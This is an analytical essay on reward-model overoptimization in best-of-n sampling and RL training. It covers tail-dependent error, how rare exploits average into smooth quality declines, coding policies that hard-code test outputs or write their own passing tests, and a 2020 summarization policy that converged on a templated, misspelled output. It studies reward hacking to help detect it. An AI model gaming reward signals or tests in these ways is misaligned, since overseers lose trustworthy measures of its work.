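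Real training doesn't reweight answers exactly, either. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights that all answers share, so making one answer more probable also changes the probability of others that the reward model never scored. A badly tuned run could damage the policy regardless of the reward model's errors. When a reader of the forum post objected to treating training as selection, the reply cited Gao and colleagues' 2022 results. They had found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak, so selection is a reasonable first approximation of training.

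### When the error depends on quality

Another reader of the post thought the independence assumption was implausible from the start, since a proxy usually tracks the goal in familiar situations and diverges from it elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues agree that the assumption seems to fail in practice. How much that failure matters depends on the form of the dependence.

The mildest form is a plain correlation between quality and error. For jointly normal V and X, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a version of the regression identity in which k becomes

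(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X))

The slope k is positive whenever quality varies more than error. If error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with quality, k can be negative, but then quality falls from the first step. Expected quality follows a straight line in either case, so this kind of correlation can't produce a peak.

A peak appears if worse answers have more variable errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, but correct answers have the higher average and incorrect ones the larger standard deviation. With few samples the averages matter most, and accuracy improves. With many samples the spread matters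 more, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 1.5 for incorrect answers, this happens at about seven samples. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25 instead, it takes about 3,000 samples. Neither distribution has a heavy tail. Incorrect answers might vary more because some are absurd and others are very convincing. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores are consistent with their theory.

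Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for quality on a continuous scale. If the error is normal but its variance depends on quality, then with enough samples best-of-n returns answers at the quality level where the error varies most, even if that level is the worst available. In their simulations where worse answers had more variable error, quality clearly declined within 512 samples in four of six settings. The largest decline left quality below that of a randomly chosen answer. In one of the four settings, the reward model's rank accuracy was still 83%, so an ordinary test of the model would have done little to reveal the problem.

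Kwa and colleagues give an example in which smaller errors make the outcome worse. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, selecting for higher scores raises expected quality without limit. But if the error is removed from every answer whose quality is more than one point from average, the best answers can no longer reach the top scores, because those require a large error. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of expected quality at 0. It should be 1, because the better answers within the middle range still need less error to reach a top score, but they are right that quality no longer rises without limit.

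When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on quality, selection can lower expected quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail for worse answers. Selection then drives expected quality towards minus infinity. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors coincide with low quality, and expected quality falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter.

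Real reward models sometimes fail in ways that independent error can't explain. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one of them, Tulu, saw the answers without the questions, the accuracy of its chosen answers peaked at four samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The top 1% of answers by its scores were correct about 3 percentage points less often than the average answer. Keeping the top 1% favours higher scores, so by the proof above the errors must have depended on correctness. Hiding the question is an artificial handicap, though, and with the questions visible none of the four models showed a clear decline. On public data covering several subjects, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

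### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Strictly speaking, no reward model has a heavy tail, because its inputs are limited in length, so there are finitely many of them and one must have the highest score. But a heavy-tailed pattern still matters if it holds as far as optimization can reach. Kwa and colleagues looked for such a pattern in two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion.

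In the first tests, which used sampled text, the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for similar sequences were ambiguous, with a hint of a heavier tail, but its scores for 16,000 passages written by the chat model Llama 2 were close to normally distributed. The Llama 2 test is more relevant because a policy starts from fluent text, not random tokens.

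Sampling says little about very rare text, so they also searched directly for inputs that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama 2's own answers. Llama 2 would almost never have written it: the natural logarithm of its probability was −1,339.7. Suppose a policy uses this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2. Its KL divergence is about

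0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

and its average reward rises by 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026. If the scores were normal, ordinary selection could gain up to five standard deviations for the same 13.35 nats. The cheap, high-scoring policies of the heavy-tail theorem were therefore not available through this input.

These measurements are evidence against heavy tails, but not strong evidence. They cover two models, both now old, and the search tried only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. They also measure the reward, not the error, and Kwa and colleagues infer from the reward that the error is probably light-tailed too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard statistical model of the tail or check whether its estimated shape was stable. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction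 δ of scores has almost no effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ, so 16,000 passages reveal little about anything rarer than one in 16,000. More samples could reveal rarer defects, but any sample has such a limit. Later work has also found worse inputs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that leading reward models can score gibberish above meaningful answers.

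Kwa and colleagues noticed that their measurements conflicted with the 2022 results from Gao and colleagues, who saw quality fall. Light-tailed, independent error should let quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because optimizing for error may activate features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

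Their theorem for light tails describes only the limit of extreme optimization, so quality can still fall and recover before that limit. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is perfect except that it adds 10 points to any answer containing a certain harmless sentence. One answer in 1,000 contains it, regardless of quality. The error takes only two values, so its tail is extremely light. With best-of-100 sampling, usually none of the answers contains the sentence, and the selected answer's quality averages 2.3. With 3,000 samples, typically about three answers contain it, and one of them almost always wins if there are any. The selected answer is then usually the best of about three instead of the best of 3,000, and average quality drops to 0.9. With 100,000 samples, about 100 answers contain the sentence, and average quality rises back to 2.5.

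A researcher who stopped at 3,000 samples would see quality rise and then fall because of an exploit, even though the error is independent and has a light tail. The error is not log-concave, so it fails the stricter condition that Gui and colleagues give for a steady rise. Light tails limit the size and frequency of large errors, but the largest errors can still share a cause. If the sentence also made answers worse, the measured tail would change little, but quality could end below its starting level.

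Conversely, a single exploit can supply the heavy tail. In one reinforcement learning experiment, Kwa and colleagues treated a reward model's score as true quality and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They used a KL penalty that adjusted automatically during training to hold the divergence near a target. Partway through, the 1-billion-parameter policy still wrote reasonable text, but with too many instances of "the". By the end, its proxy reward had passed one billion, and its answers were mostly the word "the" repeated.

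## How a few exploits can average into a smooth decline

In the earlier example, a harmless sentence worth 10 extra points appeared in one answer in 1,000 whatever the prompt. Real exploits are probably easier to find on some prompts than on others. If so, failures that are abrupt on each prompt can average into a curve as smooth as those of 2022. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how exploits could produce such a curve. It isn't evidence that they produced any measured one.

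### One prompt

Suppose the initial policy gives an exploiting answer to a prompt with probability p, and the reward model scores every exploiting answer above every ordinary one. Best-of-n returns an ordinary answer only if all n draws are ordinary, so it returns an exploiting one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 1,000, this probability reaches 10% at 105 samples and 90% at about 2,300. For any small p, the second number is about 22 times the first, so the KL divergence increases by 3.1 nats between them. Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula is an upper bound, but it is close to exact here if the exploit is a pattern that occurs in many differently worded answers.

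Even this S-shaped curve is smoother than the drop in a single sequence of draws, because it averages over many sequences. Within one sequence, an ordinary answer scores highest until the first exploiting answer appears, and then quality drops in one step.

### Many prompts

Now let p vary between prompts from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, with equal numbers of prompts in each tenfold range (a log-uniform distribution). The share of prompts on which best-of-n returns an exploiting answer is

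share(n) = (1/9.21) × ∫ [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p dp

where the integral runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and 9.21 is log 10,000. At a given n, best-of-n has almost certainly found the exploits with p far above 1/n and almost certainly missed those with p far below it. Raising n tenfold moves this boundary across one of the four tenfold ranges, so it adds about a quarter of the prompts.

Let d again be the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the best ordinary answer has a gold reward of 0.5d, and an exploiting answer is always 2 points worse than the ordinary answer it replaces. The average gold reward is then 0.5d − 2 × share(n).

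| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best ordinary answer | Exploited share | Average gold reward | Gold reward where p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.59 | 1% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.22 | 31% | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.43 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 1.62 | 80% | 0.02 | −0.38 |

The average peaks near 100 samples and then keeps falling for 7 nats. The single prompt in the last column, by contrast, is still better at 1,000 samples than at 100, then loses 1.4 points over the next two rows. The smooth decline doesn't depend on each exploit lowering the gold reward by a fixed amount. If every exploiting answer had a gold reward of −1 instead, the averages would be 0.58, 0.78, 0.52, 0.07 and −0.48.

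The average resembles the 2022 best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), because the exploited share and d² both grow in proportion to log n over the middle of the range, apart from constants. A loss proportional to the share is therefore also proportional to d². In the table's example the constants don't quite cancel, and the average is close to 0.5d − 0.22d² + 0.66 from about 1,000 samples on. If p ran from 1 in 5 down to 1 in a million, they would cancel almost perfectly, and the exploited share would stay within two percentage points of d²/12.2 from one sample to 100,000. A researcher who fitted the formula at 6 nats and checked it at 10, as Gao and colleagues did, would find that it still worked.

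The fitted coefficients can also mislead. Fitting d(α − βd) to the five averages in the table gives α of about 0.88 and β of about 0.27, with no point off by more than 0.1. But α is the curve's initial slope, and the ordinary answers improve by only 0.5 per unit of d. The fitted slope is steeper because the exploits appear late, which the formula can't represent directly.

The table assumes that p ranges over four powers of ten, but nobody has shown that the exploits of reward models vary this widely. The same arithmetic applies to any rare event that repeated sampling can find, and some of these do vary widely. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied correct solutions to 128 mathematics problems and successful attempts to get a model to answer 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails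 shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average improved much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems or prompts had extremely low success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It answered every harmful prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and its average improved faster than any power law.

### The same curve without any exploits

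A second case can have exactly the same average without any exploits. Gui and colleagues show that a best-of-n curve averaged over prompts depends only on the average quality of answers at each score rank. In the first case, an answer ranked in the top 1 in 10,000 for its prompt is an exploit on half the prompts, so the average loss at that rank is half of 2 points, or 1 point.

In the second case, every prompt behaves alike. Answers outside the top 1 in 100 lose nothing. The loss is 0.5 points at 1 in 1,000, 1 point at 1 in 10,000, 1.5 at 1 in 100,000, and 2 at 1 in a million. An over-extended feature might behave this way, with higher-ranked answers containing more unnecessary detail. The average loss at every rank is the same in both cases, so the average gold reward is the same at every n. More prompts or samples would make the two curves more precise, but the curves would still coincide.

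Random error is also hard to rule out. Independent error provably can't push quality below its starting level, but the average stays above that level up to 100,000 samples, so the proof doesn't exclude it there. At a million samples the average would be −0.16, which would rule out independent error but leave the other two explanations.

### Tilting towards an exploit

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has its own version of the S-shaped switch. Let T be the weight of the penalty. Training tries to find the policy q that maximizes

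average proxy reward − T × KL(q, initial policy)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the best possible policy as the initial policy updated by the reward as if by evidence. It multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r/T), where r is the answer's proxy reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Call the tilted policy q* and the rescaling constant Z. Substituting the formula for q* into the objective turns it into

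T log Z − T × KL(q, q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique maximum.

Suppose all ordinary answers to a prompt have the same proxy reward and exploiting answers score Δ points higher. Let s be the exploiting share under the tilted policy. Both groups share the same rescaling constant, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

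s / (1 − s) = [p / (1 − p)] × exp(Δ/T)

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of the exploit = log[p / (1 − p)] + Δ/T

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the same relation for any two answers and use it to explain why training can seem to change behaviour suddenly. A rare answer stays rare until its reward advantage divided by T offsets its low initial probability. If p is 1 in 1,000, the exploit's probability is 10% when T is 0.21Δ, 50% when T is 0.145Δ, and 90% when T is 0.11Δ. Roughly halving the penalty therefore raises the exploit's probability from 10% to 90%. In practice, ordinary answers differ in score and the best of them also gain probability, so the penalty must be weaker than in this example before the exploit becomes dominant.

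The same switch looks slow when plotted against KL divergence. If ordinary answers keep their relative probabilities, the three shares correspond to about 0.4, 2.8 and 5.9 nats. The KL divergence comes from moving probability onto a rare pattern, so the pattern's share rises almost in proportion to it. A run could cover this range in a few training steps, but a curve drawn against KL divergence would spread those steps over more than half the plot. The 2022 curves use this axis, so they could make a single abrupt switch look gradual even on one prompt.

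Wahi works through a five-answer example in which best-of-n and tilting optimize against the same defect. The reward model scores one answer highest even though its true quality is 0.1, and the initial policy gives that answer once in 200 times. Average quality starts at 0.31. Under best-of-n, it rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.1 as n grows. Under tilting, it rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty in the example, where the top-scoring answer has about a third of the probability.

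The two methods differ more when p varies between prompts. With the probabilities in the table, best-of-n needs about 70 samples to return the most common exploit half the time and about 700,000 to return the rarest, a 10,000-fold difference. Tilting puts half the probability on the most common exploit when the penalty T is about Δ/4.6 and on the rarest when T is about Δ/13.8, a threefold difference.

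### How shared weights spread an exploit

Exact tilting and best-of-n still handle each prompt separately, so finding an exploit in answers about basil plants doesn't make it more likely in answers about tax returns. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt, so an exploit that earns a high reward on one prompt can become more likely on others where the policy has never tried it.

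*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. The reward came from tests with a deliberate loophole, not from a reward model, so a program could recognize most exploiting answers. In one version, the policy could write its own test function and pass it with a wrong solution. In the other, it could hard-code the outputs of tests it had seen. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole.

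Under best-of-n, p and n determine how often an exploit wins. In these runs, the initial rate predicted onset poorly, and a policy that exploited the loophole more often before training could take much longer to reach onset. The order of the prompts also mattered. The researchers designed four orderings to delay exploitation, using a simulator to help choose them. Runs with these orderings reached onset 97% later on average than runs with four baseline orderings of the same problems. Prompt order can't affect best-of-n, which handles each prompt independently.

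The simulator tracks the log-odds of correct and exploiting answers on each problem. When a sampled answer earns more reward than the others for its problem, the simulator adjusts the log-odds on that problem and on all the rest by amounts learned from earlier runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter one. Its forecasts of the median onset were typically off by 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five actual runs of the same training recipe. Together with the effect of ordering, this accuracy makes it unlikely that the prompts were independent of one another in this training, though it doesn't prove that the learned influences are the real ones.

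This carry-over can undo the smoothing. In the invented example, the most common and the rarest exploits start 9.2 apart in log-odds. Suppose that when exploits take over on all the other prompts, an exploit's log-odds on the remaining ones rise by 4.6, which multiplies its odds by 100. The average share would then go from 10% to 90% over about half the range of Δ/T that it would take without carry-over. If the increase in log-odds were somewhat larger than 9.2, each takeover would set off enough others to make the average share jump.

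Correct behaviour also spreads through shared weights, and it competes with the exploit. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe training runs in which hacking receded while the policy solved problems legitimately, then returned. Hacking returned sooner when they allowed fewer correct answers to contribute to each update. On easier problems, one of their two policies never went back to hacking, but the other, which solved fewer of them, did. A policy that has started using an exploit on a prompt may therefore later return to answering it correctly.

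### Averaging over runs and kinds of exploit

Researchers often average several runs that differ only in their random seed, which smooths the curve just as averaging over prompts does. Deng and colleagues found that the onset varied between repeated runs of one recipe, so averaging sudden rises that start at different times produces a slope. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classified the emergence of hacking in reinforcement learning as gradual in 67% of cases, sudden in 24% and intermittent in 9%, and a mean curve would hide the sudden and intermittent cases.

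Policies also discover different exploits at different times. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model judge one known bias per run by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature. On an instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit a bias towards particular words at step 116, one towards a fixed format at step 301, and one towards self-praise at step 478. It tended to exploit a bias sooner if the feature was already correlated with good answers early in training. Hacking appeared in six runs across two tasks, and in five of them the feature became much more common within 100 steps of the policy starting to exploit it. The exception was the fixed format, which the 4-billion-parameter policy could produce only 66% of the time even when asked. A judge with all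 three biases might produce a decline lasting several hundred steps as the policy adopted each exploit separately, though Wang and colleagues didn't combine them.

Averaging also lets gains on some prompts cancel losses on others. Between 10 and 100 samples in the table, the average gold reward rises by 0.21 because ordinary answers get better, even though the exploit spreads to another 8% of the prompts. A developer who stopped at the highest average would already be returning answers that use the exploit for about one prompt in 12.

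Gui and colleagues report a case of such dilution. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, using half the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. Compared with always drawing 32 samples, the limit raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. In the six combinations where the top-ranked answers were worse than average, all on programming tasks, it raised accuracy by 9 points.

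Accuracy on problems with a single right answer is a clear example, because each answer is either right or wrong and can't decline gradually. Yu and colleagues measured a drop of about 8 points in accuracy on school mathematics, so some selected answers must have changed from right to wrong. The accuracy curve would be the same whether 8 problems in 100 became wrong, or 30 became wrong while 22 became right.

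### Plots that would separate the explanations

Three kinds of plot keep information that the average curve discards.

| Plot | Random error | Over-extended feature | A few exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward on each prompt as optimization increases | Irregular rises and falls | Most prompts decline gradually, around the same point | Sudden drops at different points on different prompts |
| Distribution of gold rewards at one KL divergence | With heavy tails, a drift back towards the initial distribution | The whole distribution shifts down | A lower group of answers grows |
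| Frequency of patterns during optimization | No particular pattern spreads | Length or some other property keeps growing in most answers | A recognizable pattern becomes common across unrelated prompts |

Plotting individual prompts works best when the gold reward is a graded score, because with right-or-wrong marking every prompt jumps whichever explanation is true. For best-of-n, it also helps to follow single sequences of draws, since averaging over batches smooths each drop back into an S-curve. Even then, random error can make one prompt drop sharply, as happened with the riddle in the 2022 paper. Many sharp drops, each followed by the same kind of answer, would be evidence of an exploit.

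At 10,000 samples, the two cases have identical averages but different distributions. In the first, 56% of the returned answers are 2 points worse than the ordinary winner and the rest are unharmed. In the second, nearly all are roughly 1.1 points worse, with a standard deviation of 0.28, against 1.0 in the first. A histogram of the first case might still not show two peaks, because two equal bell-shaped groups whose centres are 2 points apart merge into a single hump once each has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting each prompt's gold reward under light optimization from its gold reward under heavy optimization can reduce this blurring, because it removes the differences between easy and hard prompts.

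A pattern's frequency is easy to plot when the researcher planted the pattern. Wang and colleagues tracked how many high-scoring answers contained the planted pattern, along with the gap between the biased score and the same judge's score without the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the step when both passed a threshold. With an ordinary reward model, someone has to notice the pattern first. Because a pattern can spread without harming quality, researchers also need to compare gold rewards between answers to the same prompt with and without it.

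For best-of-n, a known pattern also allows a stricter test. A researcher can count how often the pattern appears in ordinary samples for each prompt, put those rates into 1 − (1 − p)^n, and predict the exploited share at every n before running the selection. The formula assumes that a response with the pattern is selected whenever one appears, so a lower observed share would show that the reward model favours the pattern less strongly or less consistently. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar method for success rates. In tests on synthetic data, its error in estimating the slope of the average curve was about a tenth of the error from fitting the curve directly. The number of prompts on which the pattern is too rare to appear in the samples has to be estimated from a fitted distribution. The initial rates would be much less useful for forecasting reinforcement learning, where the exploit's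 later spread also depends on which prompts the policy trains on and in what order.

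## Summaries that converged on one template

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human judges to measure a rise and fall in summary quality, two years before Gao and colleagues measured one. The paper also prints summaries from a policy far past the peak, and they all follow one template.

### A curve judged by people

People who write long posts on the forum Reddit often add a one- or two-sentence summary, marked TL;DR for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They trained a model to imitate these summaries and used it as the initial policy. Hired labellers compared summaries to provide training data for the reward model. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, and many asked for advice.

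The researchers ran the overoptimization experiment with an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They trained several policies against it with PPO, each with a different KL penalty weight, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. As optimization increased, people preferred the policy's summaries more often at first and then less often, and the preference rate fell below what the reward model predicted. The paper reports that the reward model eventually became "anti-correlated with human preferences".

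Since the labellers compared whole policies with the posters' summaries, this probably means that the policies with the highest proxy rewards wrote the summaries people liked least. Heavy-tailed random error could also cause that, as long as quality stayed above its starting level. It doesn't follow that the reward model would rank two summaries from the same policy backwards. Stiennon and colleagues tested this for their final 6.7-billion-parameter models, which they had optimized only moderately. The reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs from the supervised model and 62.3% of pairs from the optimized policy. But the labellers' agreement with each other fell even more, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the second set of pairs may simply have been harder to judge.

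Each point on the overoptimization curve is a separately trained policy. If the policies switched suddenly to a template as the penalty weakened, the switch could fall between two points and look like a gradual decline.

The most heavily optimized policy whose summaries appear in the paper had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the initial policy. Its summaries were typically more than 10^108 times as probable under the optimized policy as under the initial one, so best-of-n could never have found them. The reward model's training data contained nothing similar. Of its roughly 47,000 comparisons, about 2,600 included a summary from a reinforcement learning policy, and that policy was only 1.8 nats from its starting point. The most heavily optimized best-of-n summaries in the data were selected from 63 samples, which corresponds to 3.2 nats.

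### Eight summaries with one skeleton

The paper prints eight summaries from the 250-nat policy next to the posters' own. One poster wants to learn gymnastics, another has had a broken fridge for a month, a third has a roommate who secretly collects rent from a guest, and a fourth lost a job almost a year ago. Yet in nearly all of the policy's summaries, someone stubbornly does something despite a reasonable offer, and several areas of life suffer. The poster then insults this conduct and begs for help.

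| Feature | Number of summaries, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| "despite", in a clause that ends with three question marks | 8 |
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| "pls" in the closing words | 8 |
| A wish to change somebody's policy, behaviour or attitude | 7 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| A "compromise" that somebody has tried | 6 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

The summary about a landlord who won't repair a fridge has 32 words, and 23 of them appear in the same order in the summary about a roommate who is pocketing rent.

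Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say that they still reflect "the rough gist of the post". This is true of the summaries about the fridge and the roommate. Others distort the story, apparently to fit a template about a stubborn person. The would-be gymnast is described as a man who keeps putting off his hobby. One poster complained that a replacement at work watches Netflix all day, but the summary describes an employee postponing a replacement. Another summary describes a girlfriend who covers her tracks online as one who snoops. The paper prints the posters' own summaries here, not the full posts, so some of the odd details may come from the posts themselves.

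The summaries are supposed to stay under 48 tokens, so every word of the template takes space from the content. This does more harm than adding a stock sentence to a good answer. The templated summaries are much worse than the ordinary human summaries that the initial policy imitated. If they are typical, quality ended below its starting level. Selection alone cannot cause that if the reward model's error is unrelated to quality.

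The same misspelling in all eight summaries also counts against random error, especially as the posts have almost nothing in common.

Some parts of the template, such as its length, look like useful features taken too far. The gymnastics summary has 34 words, twice as many as the poster's own. Labellers had liked longer summaries within the length limit, and length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback and supervised models.

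The plea for help probably arose in a similar way. Under the labelling instructions, a summary should match the purpose of the post, for example by asking for advice. In the three Reddit examples printed with ratings in the paper, the moderately optimized 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended every summary with a question, and labellers rated these summaries 5, 7 and 7 out of 7. Ending with a question was thus often a good idea, but the heavily optimized policy turned the question into "pls halp".

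The misspellings are harder to explain this way, because "thoghtwise" doesn't improve a summary even when used once. The template seems to combine useful features taken too far with at least one exploit.

### From the probes to the template

Stiennon and colleagues also probed their reward models with pairs in which one summary was meant to be better. These three probes show how often each model chose the better one:

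| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3-billion model | 6.7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary summary | The same summary with the people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The post's title | The title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| The poster's summary | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The last probe used only posts from a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves, so a request for advice was out of place. The smaller model still preferred the version with the question about two-thirds of the time. The policy may have learned to add pleas for help because the reward model preferred them.

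This argument has several gaps. The policy was trained against an earlier reward model, while the probes apparently used the final ones. By then the training data had grown to about 65,000 comparisons, including about 12,000 with summaries from policies optimized against the earlier model. Those extra comparisons could have weakened or strengthened the reward model's tendency to score questions highly.

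The probe also measures how often the question scores higher, but not by how much. A policy gains little from a question that adds a hundredth of a point, even if it does so every time.

Adding a question also makes a summary longer, which makes the question's own effect harder to isolate. In another test, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made the summary longer, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 86.8% of the time, almost as often as human judges did (88.6%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 63.6% of the time, compared with 76.2% for human judges. Some of the question's success may therefore come from a preference for longer summaries. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length would have separated the effect of the question from the effect of length.

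Even if the probe's result for questions is correct, it explains only the end of the template, not the stubborn person, the failed compromise or the spelling. A direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to delete one element at a time from the eight summaries and score them again with the reward model used to train the policy.

The two models also had different weaknesses. The larger one usually rejected the added question but was much more likely to reward a repeated title, so a policy optimized against it might well have converged on a different template.

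### When the template took over

All eight summaries come from one policy at the far end of the curve. The paper calls its ordinary samples "non-cherry-picked" but doesn't say how the researchers chose these eight. It also doesn't include samples from policies near the peak, so the template may have caused the fall from the beginning or appeared only after quality had dropped.

The KL divergences provide a weak clue. Three of the policies trained against the earlier reward model had penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and reached 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. If proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, an exact exponential tilt with penalty weight T gives

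KL = s² / (2T²)

Starting from 3.8 nats at a weight of 0.10, this predicts 7.8 and 15.2 nats at the other two weights. The actual values are somewhat higher, but they don't show the jump one might expect if a remote template had suddenly taken over. However, PPO only approximates the tilted distribution, and measurements at three weights could miss a lot.

Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated the quality of best-of-n and PPO summaries similarly when the two had the same average proxy reward. Best-of-n could not have produced the full template, so something else probably limited quality over the range of rewards that both methods reached. Length or ordinary misjudgements could then explain the early part of the fall in quality, and the template could explain the later part.

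### The same task since 2020

Researchers still use the Reddit task, usually with limits that rule out some kinds of failure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, cuts summaries off at 50 tokens and has GPT-4 compare them with the posters' own summaries. The cap leaves little room for padding, and GPT-4 judges one post at a time, so it would miss a template shared across summaries.

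Not all overoptimized summaries become as emotional as those of the 2020 policy, which all contained insults. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) lists wordiness, excessive hedging and a flattened style as typical signs of reward hacking in summarization, and reports that RLHF disproportionately suppresses words that carry sentiment. The task evidently doesn't determine which style a policy develops, and differences between reward models are a likely reason for the different results.

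Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the Reddit task with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. With ordinary PPO, the gold reward of a 1-billion-parameter policy levelled off. The researchers then paused training at intervals and retrained the proxy on the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to write, and they also began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy. With two retrainings, the share of summaries that the gold reward model preferred to the posters' own rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

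The reweighting may have contributed little to this gain. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues compressed them so much that no pair could count for more than 1.0023 times its normal weight. A pair that the current policy was 10^40 times less likely to write than the initial policy still counted for about 91% of its normal weight. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point of the KL penalty without retraining the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model, which could still be used to improve the policy when PPO levelled off.

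The rest may come from using a fresh reward model. Coste and colleagues found that proxies trained on identical data can differ in whether they overoptimize. A trick that exploits one proxy's accidental errors could lose its reward under the next, whereas a preference for length that comes from the training comparisons would persist. Retraining with equal weights would test this idea, but the reported comparisons don't include it.

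The paper's printed samples include summaries of a post about a dog that may have eaten chocolate. The summaries from all four training methods shown ask for help, as the post does. The gold reward model gave its highest score, −7.06, to one that ends with a question and a request for advice, and its lowest, −13.7, to one that repeats "What do I do?" three times. A plea for help is still rewarded on this task, but these summaries are readable and don't resemble the 2020 template.

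In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied the moving reference point by itself. Resetting it every so often raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three policies also improved clearly, but the fourth, which already won 82.5% of comparisons, did not.

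In one run, the researchers also tracked the proxy's prediction error on the policy's current summaries. After each reset, the error fell as training continued past the point where the proxy reward had levelled off. If distance from the initial policy were all that mattered, the error should have kept growing.

Their explanation is that reward hacking often happens at sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer changes its proxy reward a lot. Suppose two similar answers differ in true reward by at most g points, but their proxy rewards differ by more than K, which is larger than g. The proxy must then be wrong about the pair. If a fraction P of the policy's pairs are like this, the proxy's average training penalty exceeds that of a perfect reward model by at least

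2(σ(K) − σ(g))² × P

where σ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns a score difference into a probability. With g = 0.2, K = 2 and one such pair in ten, the excess is at least 0.022.

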